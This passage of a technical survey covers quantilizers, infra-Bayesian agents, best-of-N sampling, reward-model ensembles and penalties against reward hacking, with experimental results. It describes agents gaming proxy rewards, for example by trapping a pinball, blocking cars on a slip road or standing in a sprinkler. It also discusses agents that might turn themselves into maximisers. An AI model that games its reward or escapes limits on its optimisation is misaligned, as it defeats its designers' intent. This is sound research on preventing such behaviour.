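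The set in the example is not rectangular, because if "yes" makes u₁ 90% likely, "no" must make it 10% likely. Adding the missing combinations would make the set rectangular, but it would also add a prior under which u₂ is certain whatever the message. The agent would then plan on action 3 from the start, which guarantees 4. It would be consistent, but only because it ignored the fact that u₁ has probability 1/2. A narrower rectangular set works better if the designers can justify it. For example, if the probability of u₁ is between 0.45 and 0.55 after either message, with every combination allowed, action 1 guarantees 4.5 both before and after the message.

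Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism, which changes how the agent updates. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they present it as a remedy for priors that do not contain the truth. They add that it leads naturally to updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the plan it would have chosen before seeing any evidence. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and plans for the worst one. When it updates, it also records how much utility its policy would have earned under each hypothesis if the observation had been different.

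In the example, the agent has seen "yes", and it had planned to take action 1 after either message. If "yes" points to u₂, action 1 gives 0 now but would have given 10 after "no", so the plan averages 5 over the two messages. If "yes" points to u₁, action 1 gives 10 now, and the average is again 5. Switching to action 3 would lower the average to 2 if "yes" points to u₁, so the agent keeps to its plan.

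This consistency has the odd consequence that the agent's choice depends on what it would have done in a situation that did not occur. If it had planned to take action 3 after "no", the same calculation would favour action 3 after "yes" as well. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend as an introduction, extends the standard theory of reinforcement learning to such agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that they have an advantage in the worst case.

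### Whether a cautious agent would become a maximiser

An agent that can rewrite its own code or build other agents might abandon its decision rule as well as its plan. Armstrong raised this problem for satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches its target. Unless others penalise maximisers, handing the task to a maximiser of the same utility function yields at least as much expected utility as doing the task itself. For an agent that can modify itself, becoming a maximiser may also be the easiest way to reach the target.

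A commenter gave the example of a game show. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips wins 8 if it loses a coin toss. If it wins the toss, the host offers it 9 paperclips, and if it refuses, it gets 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so it expects 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse and expects 9, so the satisficer would meet its target by becoming a maximiser.

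Other commenters replied that a satisficer could choose its whole plan in advance and decide to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. Another suggestion was to build the limit into the utility function, so that 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9. Both agents then expect 8.5, so there is no reason to switch. Armstrong answered that this agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

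In *Reflective stability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls a satisficer reflectively consistent because it would approve of building another satisficer. But it is not reflectively stable, because it might also approve of building a maximiser. An agent that only wants paperclips is stable in this sense, so stability does not make an agent safe.

The objection is weaker against Taylor's quantilizer, which, as MIRI pointed out, seldom delegates to a maximiser if actions drawn from D seldom do. If one in 100,000 actions drawn from D delegates to a maximiser, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one in 1,000 decisions. Over 1,000 separate decisions, however, the chance that it delegates at least once could be as high as 63%, and a single maximiser may be enough to cause lasting harm.

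*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* makes a stronger claim for stability. An agent that guards against the worst utility function in a set, such as a quantilizer, would lower its own guarantee if it removed the random draw from its code and always took its top-rated action. The usual objection to agents that randomise, that they could do better by their own standard without the random draw, therefore applies to an agent with a single utility function but not to this kind.

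The post also proves a consistency theorem. After each observation, the agent updates its set of utility functions and adds to each function a constant that accounts for what its policy would have earned in the situations that did not occur. Following the updated set is then at least as good, as judged before any observations, as switching to any other utility function or set of them. The agent therefore has no incentive to turn itself into an ordinary maximiser.

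One commenter objected that the assumed limit on hidden loss assumes away most of the difficulty. If the limit holds for whole plans, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable, because D can give only very little probability to any plan that builds a harmful maximiser. But designers would struggle to find a D for which the limit holds. If D is a simple distribution over possible plans, plans that build optimisers may make up most of the top-rated ones. If they are one in 10,000 of all plans and the proxy ranks them highest, a quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 builds an optimiser every time. A distribution based on human behaviour may not help either, because even if people would build quantilizers and maximisers equally often, the proxy could still rank maximisers higher.

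The commenter suggested drawing simple boundaries around familiar plans and situations and letting the adversary do more harm outside them. The agent would then expect a bad worst case from any optimiser that took it across a boundary. But an agent with boundaries around situations might also try to stop people from doing anything that led to an unfamiliar world.

Even an agent that builds only quantilizers can lose its guarantee. *Recursive Quantilizers II* considers a scheme in which quantilization selects a question-answering system, which then helps supply the reference distribution and utility function for the next round. Each round can multiply the bound on the chance of catastrophe by 1/q. If that chance is one in a million under the first reference distribution and q = 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after six rounds.

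If every round became much better at recognising catastrophes, the additional risks might shrink quickly enough for the total to stay small. The post does not prove that this would happen. It also describes how errors could accumulate, because a poor utility function in one round can select a poor system, which then supplies a worse utility function for the next. The first reference distribution would therefore already have to make good systems very likely, and constructing such a distribution may be as hard as solving the original problem.

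## What experiments with learned agents have found

The theory assumes that an agent knows the reference distribution D and follows its chosen policy exactly. An agent that learns from data has only a limited sample of behaviour to learn from, and its neural network only approximates the policy its designers intended.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

In 2019 Carey published an early direct test of quantilization with learned agents. In three standard reinforcement learning tasks, he gave the agents a proxy that differed from the real aim. Recorded human attempts, called trajectories, served as D. Each trajectory counted as a single action, so a 0.1-quantilizer was a network that learned to imitate only the tenth of trajectories with the highest proxy utility.

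| Task | Human trajectories | Proxy utility | True utility | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
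| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper trajectories in about four hours, although his counts for each add up to 3,735. The pinball games came from a public dataset. He compared quantilizers, with q as low as 0.01, against a network that imitated all the trajectories and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

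The quantilizers achieved more true utility than the maximiser in all three tasks, but they seldom beat imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitation, while quantilizers with a larger q did about as well. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but in those two tasks it outperformed only the maximiser.

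The theory would have suggested different results. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because trapping the ball can only make true utility lower than the score. In the other two tasks, the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, so only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey mentions two sources of error that could explain the gap. The agents had samples from D but not D itself, and the networks only approximated the quantilizer's policy. These errors were probably worst in Video Pinball, where the top 1% of trajectories is only about four, compared with about 38 in Hopper, and where a deep network also had to learn from images of the screen. Lowering q did not clearly raise the proxy score in pinball, so the networks there were not behaving much like quantilizers. The result does not contradict the guarantee, which covers only an exact quantilizer.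 The quantilizers that Everitt and colleagues tested on a small grid avoided this difficulty because they could visit every tile.

The proxy was also more helpful in Hopper, because forward lean correlated with true performance in the human trajectories. The trajectories with the highest proxy scores therefore tended to be good.

No developer is known to have trained or run a recent AI system as a quantilizer, but many language model developers use a method that limits the density ratio as a quantilizer does.

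### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a language model draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The reference distribution D is the model's ordinary distribution of answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as one of the most widely used ways to improve answers without further training.

The method can return an answer a only if a is among the N draws. The probability of that is at most N × D(a), so

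p(a) ≤ N × D(a).

The average hidden loss is at most N times that of D, both under this method and under a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

The quantilizer gets more proxy utility within this limit. Suppose the scores of answers drawn from D are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N scores averages N/(N + 1), while a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/N of answers averages 1 − 1/(2N). For N = 10, the averages are 0.909 and 0.95. Best-of-10 does worse because about 35% of the time none of its ten draws is in the top tenth of answers. A quantilizer can average 0.909 with a density ratio of only 5.5, so best-of-10 allows almost twice the worst-case hidden loss for the same proxy utility.

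A developer could recover most of the difference by drawing 100 answers and returning one of the best ten at random. This keeps the density ratio at most 10 and raises the average score to about 0.946, but it requires ten times as many draws.

The comparison reverses if designers measure departure from D by KL divergence. When scores never tie, the KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − 1 + 1/N, an earlier result that *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison. For N = 10 this is 1.40, and a quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q = 0.25 and averages only 0.88. Best-of-10 makes only the very best answers close to ten times as likely as under D, which KL divergence penalises less than a cap on the largest probability ratio does.

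### What happens as N grows

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an influential study of how language models over-optimise a reward model. They used a large reward model to stand in for true utility and a smaller one as the proxy, and later researchers copied this setup. According to Aminian and colleagues, the results show that true reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from D when the agent optimises it directly. When the agent optimises a proxy, moving further from D can eventually make the answers worse.

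Huang and colleagues explain the decline in best-of-N by assuming a limit on the reward model's average squared error under D. If this average is ε², the earlier bound for squared losses limits the average error under best-of-N to ε√N, because no density ratio exceeds N. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, errors in the reward model can reduce expected true utility by at most 0.1 at N = 4 and at most 0.5 at N = 100. This bound grows more slowly than the worst hidden loss under a mean-loss budget, which grows in proportion to N. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the harm does grow with √N, apart from logarithmic factors.

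A small N avoids this harm but may not produce any good answers. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case regret of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method's regret shrinks in proportion to ε. Best-of-N falls short because N determines both how many answers the agent considers and how far it trusts the reward model.

Their alternative uses a chi-squared penalty to separate the two. As before, the best policy chooses each answer with probability proportional to D(a) × max(U(a) − t, 0). The program draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate the threshold t. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds t, and returns the first it accepts. In the ten-action example with t = 7, it would accept action 8 a third of the time, action 9 two thirds of the time and action 10 always. This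 produces the probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 found earlier. The strength of the penalty determines t, so drawing more answers makes the estimate of t more accurate without making the agent less cautious.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with known answers from school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry sections of a broad knowledge test (MMLU), and a set of harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and reused samples of these. Best-of-N chose from 8,192 answers. The table gives each method's percentage change in accuracy relative to ordinary answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with best-of-N first and the chi-squared method second.

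| Test | OASST reward model (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion) | Llama (3 billion) | ArmoRM (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 16.2 / 21.1 |
| MATH | 3.3 / 3.4 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made the answers less accurate on two of the three tests. The chi-squared method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best penalty strength while keeping N at 8,192. Best-of-N might have done better with a smaller N.

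They suggest that the gap was small because each answer was either right or wrong. The ideal policy then draws from the correct answers in proportion to D, so each has the same density ratio, and best-of-N with a suitable N is already close to optimal. They expect a larger gap on tasks with finer distinctions, such as judging whole proofs.

### Choosing less sharply

Soft best-of-N also draws N answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(U/λ). As λ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-N, and when λ is very large, it is almost equally likely to pick any of the N answers.

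If scores lie between 0 and 1, an answer has the best chance of selection when it scores 1 and all the others score 0. The density ratio is therefore at most

N/(1 + (N − 1) exp(−1/λ)).

For N = 100 and λ = 0.5, this expression equals 6.9, compared with 100 for ordinary best-of-N. At this λ it stays below 7.4 however many answers the agent draws, so soft best-of-N has a fixed cap like a quantilizer's. Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-N is at most the logarithm of the same expression.

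One experiment tested soft selection on a language model with one billion parameters, using prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A larger language model's ratings of how harmless the answers were stood in for true utility. The proxies were one strong and one weak reward model, with each model's scores rescaled using 256 answers per prompt. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N did worse when N was large, and soft selection reduced the decline. The differences were small, with average harmlessness staying roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strong reward model, harmlessness varied over a much wider range, so the quality of the proxy mattered more than the selection rule.

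*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidates, N, grew, best-of-N increasingly selected movements whose predicted scores were too high. The paper cites *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) as evidence that spreading the choice over several high-scoring answers reduces the problem in language models.

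The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still picks the highest-scoring answer, but first subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with how unusual the answer is compared with the model's typical ones. If the penalty is at least as large as the reward model's error on unusual answers and close to zero on good ones, the corrected score is a cautious estimate of true utility. Unlike a quantilizer, this method can reject the top-rated answer altogether. But it requires a good measure of where the reward model is unreliable, whereas a quantilizer requires only the average hidden loss under D.

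### Taking the worst of several reward models

Developers can also apply the maximin rule to the proxy. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and score each answer by the lowest rating it gets from any of them. The models in the ensemble serve as the candidate utility functions.

Aminian and colleagues cite two studies of reward model ensembles. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles help limit over-optimisation, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

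The main weakness is that reward models can share errors, as Hahami and colleagues warned. Taking the lowest rating protects the agent only if at least one model gives a bad answer a low rating. Suppose that each of three reward models greatly overrates 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only one answer in 1,000, and a batch of 100 answers contains such an answer about 10% of the time. If their errors overlap so that all three overrate the same 5% of answers, a batch of 100 contains one more than 99% of the time, and best-of-100 will probably select it.

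Adding more models helps little if they learned from the same comparisons or started from the same language model.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied how to prevent reward hacking in agents that act over many steps, rather than choosing among finished answers as best-of-N does.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, which plays the role of D, and assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions it visits. The proxy can be wrong by any amount in states that the base policy never reaches. They argue that designers choose proxies in roughly this way. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive as they normally do. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy.

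To state their bound, let p and D be the shares of visits that the agent and the base policy make to each combination of state and action. Let u and v be the proxy and true rewards after shifting and rescaling each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under D. Then

E_p[v] ≥ (1/r) × (E_p[u] − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of p from D.

In the proof, the part of the proxy that true reward does not explain, u − rv, has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under p is at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. The proxy may be wrong in both directions here. A large hidden gain cannot offset an unlimited hidden loss, because both add to the variance.

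In the ten-action example, the 0.3-quantilizer has E_p[u] = 1.22 and χ² = 2.33. If r is 0.9, its expected true utility is at least 0.61 standard deviations above imitation's. Always taking action 10 guarantees a gain of only 0.29. If r is 0.6, the quantilizer no longer guarantees any gain, and always taking action 10 could be 1.39 standard deviations worse than imitation. A milder policy that takes each action with probability proportional to U − 1 still guarantees a gain of 0.21.

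Such a policy does not always exist when the agent cannot fully control which states it visits. Laidlaw and colleagues give examples in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Designers can estimate the bound without measuring the agent's true reward, but they need to know the correlation r. A learned reward function meets the assumption if its squared error is small on the base policy's behaviour. For example, an average squared error of at most 10% of the variance of true reward implies a correlation of at least 0.9.

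Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities alone fail to provide such a bound in general. In one of their simulations, an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The agent can stay close to the base policy at every step by giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits discourages this because the base policy seldom reaches those glucose levels.

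The penalty uses a second network, trained to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's. This network estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, and the training method lowers the agent's reward where the ratio is high.

Researchers tested penalties in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the agent controls a few cars and can raise average speed by stopping one on a slip road so that the cars behind it never join the motorway. In a pandemic simulation, the agent sets lockdown rules, and its proxy objective leaves out some political costs. The other settings were a glucose simulation, a language model and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered to it.

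The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
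| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| Training on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

The proxy and true rewards were correlated under the base policy in every setting, but the agent trained without a penalty always did much worse than the base policy. Penalties on actions improved little or not at all on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. Penalties on visits improved on the base policy in all four settings where the distinction between the two kinds of penalty matters.

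The penalties in the table are based on visits to state-action pairs, and for these the chi-squared penalty always did better than the KL penalty. The evidence is more mixed when the penalties are based only on visits to states. The KL penalty then had the better median in both the pandemic simulation (−10.24 against −10.68) and the traffic simulation, although its traffic results varied enormously between runs.

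For the language model, a whole answer counts as a single action, so a penalty on actions is the same as a penalty on visits. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for true reward. The chi-squared penalty's median result was only slightly better than the KL penalty's, but it was more reliable. Another language model judged the trained models' answers against the base model's. It preferred the answers from models trained with the chi-squared penalty in 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run. With the KL penalty, the figure ranged from 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking. A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, which is also why it can fail when errors have heavy tails.

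All these figures depend on choosing the penalty strength by looking at true reward, which designers usually cannot do. In the traffic simulation, the best strength for the chi-squared penalty on visits gave −1.15, but a quarter of that strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. The theory recommends a strength of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so designers can set it if they can estimate r.

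A penalty that is strong enough in theory can still fail in training. In the glucose simulation, a chi-squared penalty on visits with a strength of one standard deviation gave a median of −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. An agent that optimised this penalised reward exactly could not do worse than the base policy, since it could always copy that policy. The shortfall therefore suggests errors in training or in the estimated density ratio, which the bound does not cover.
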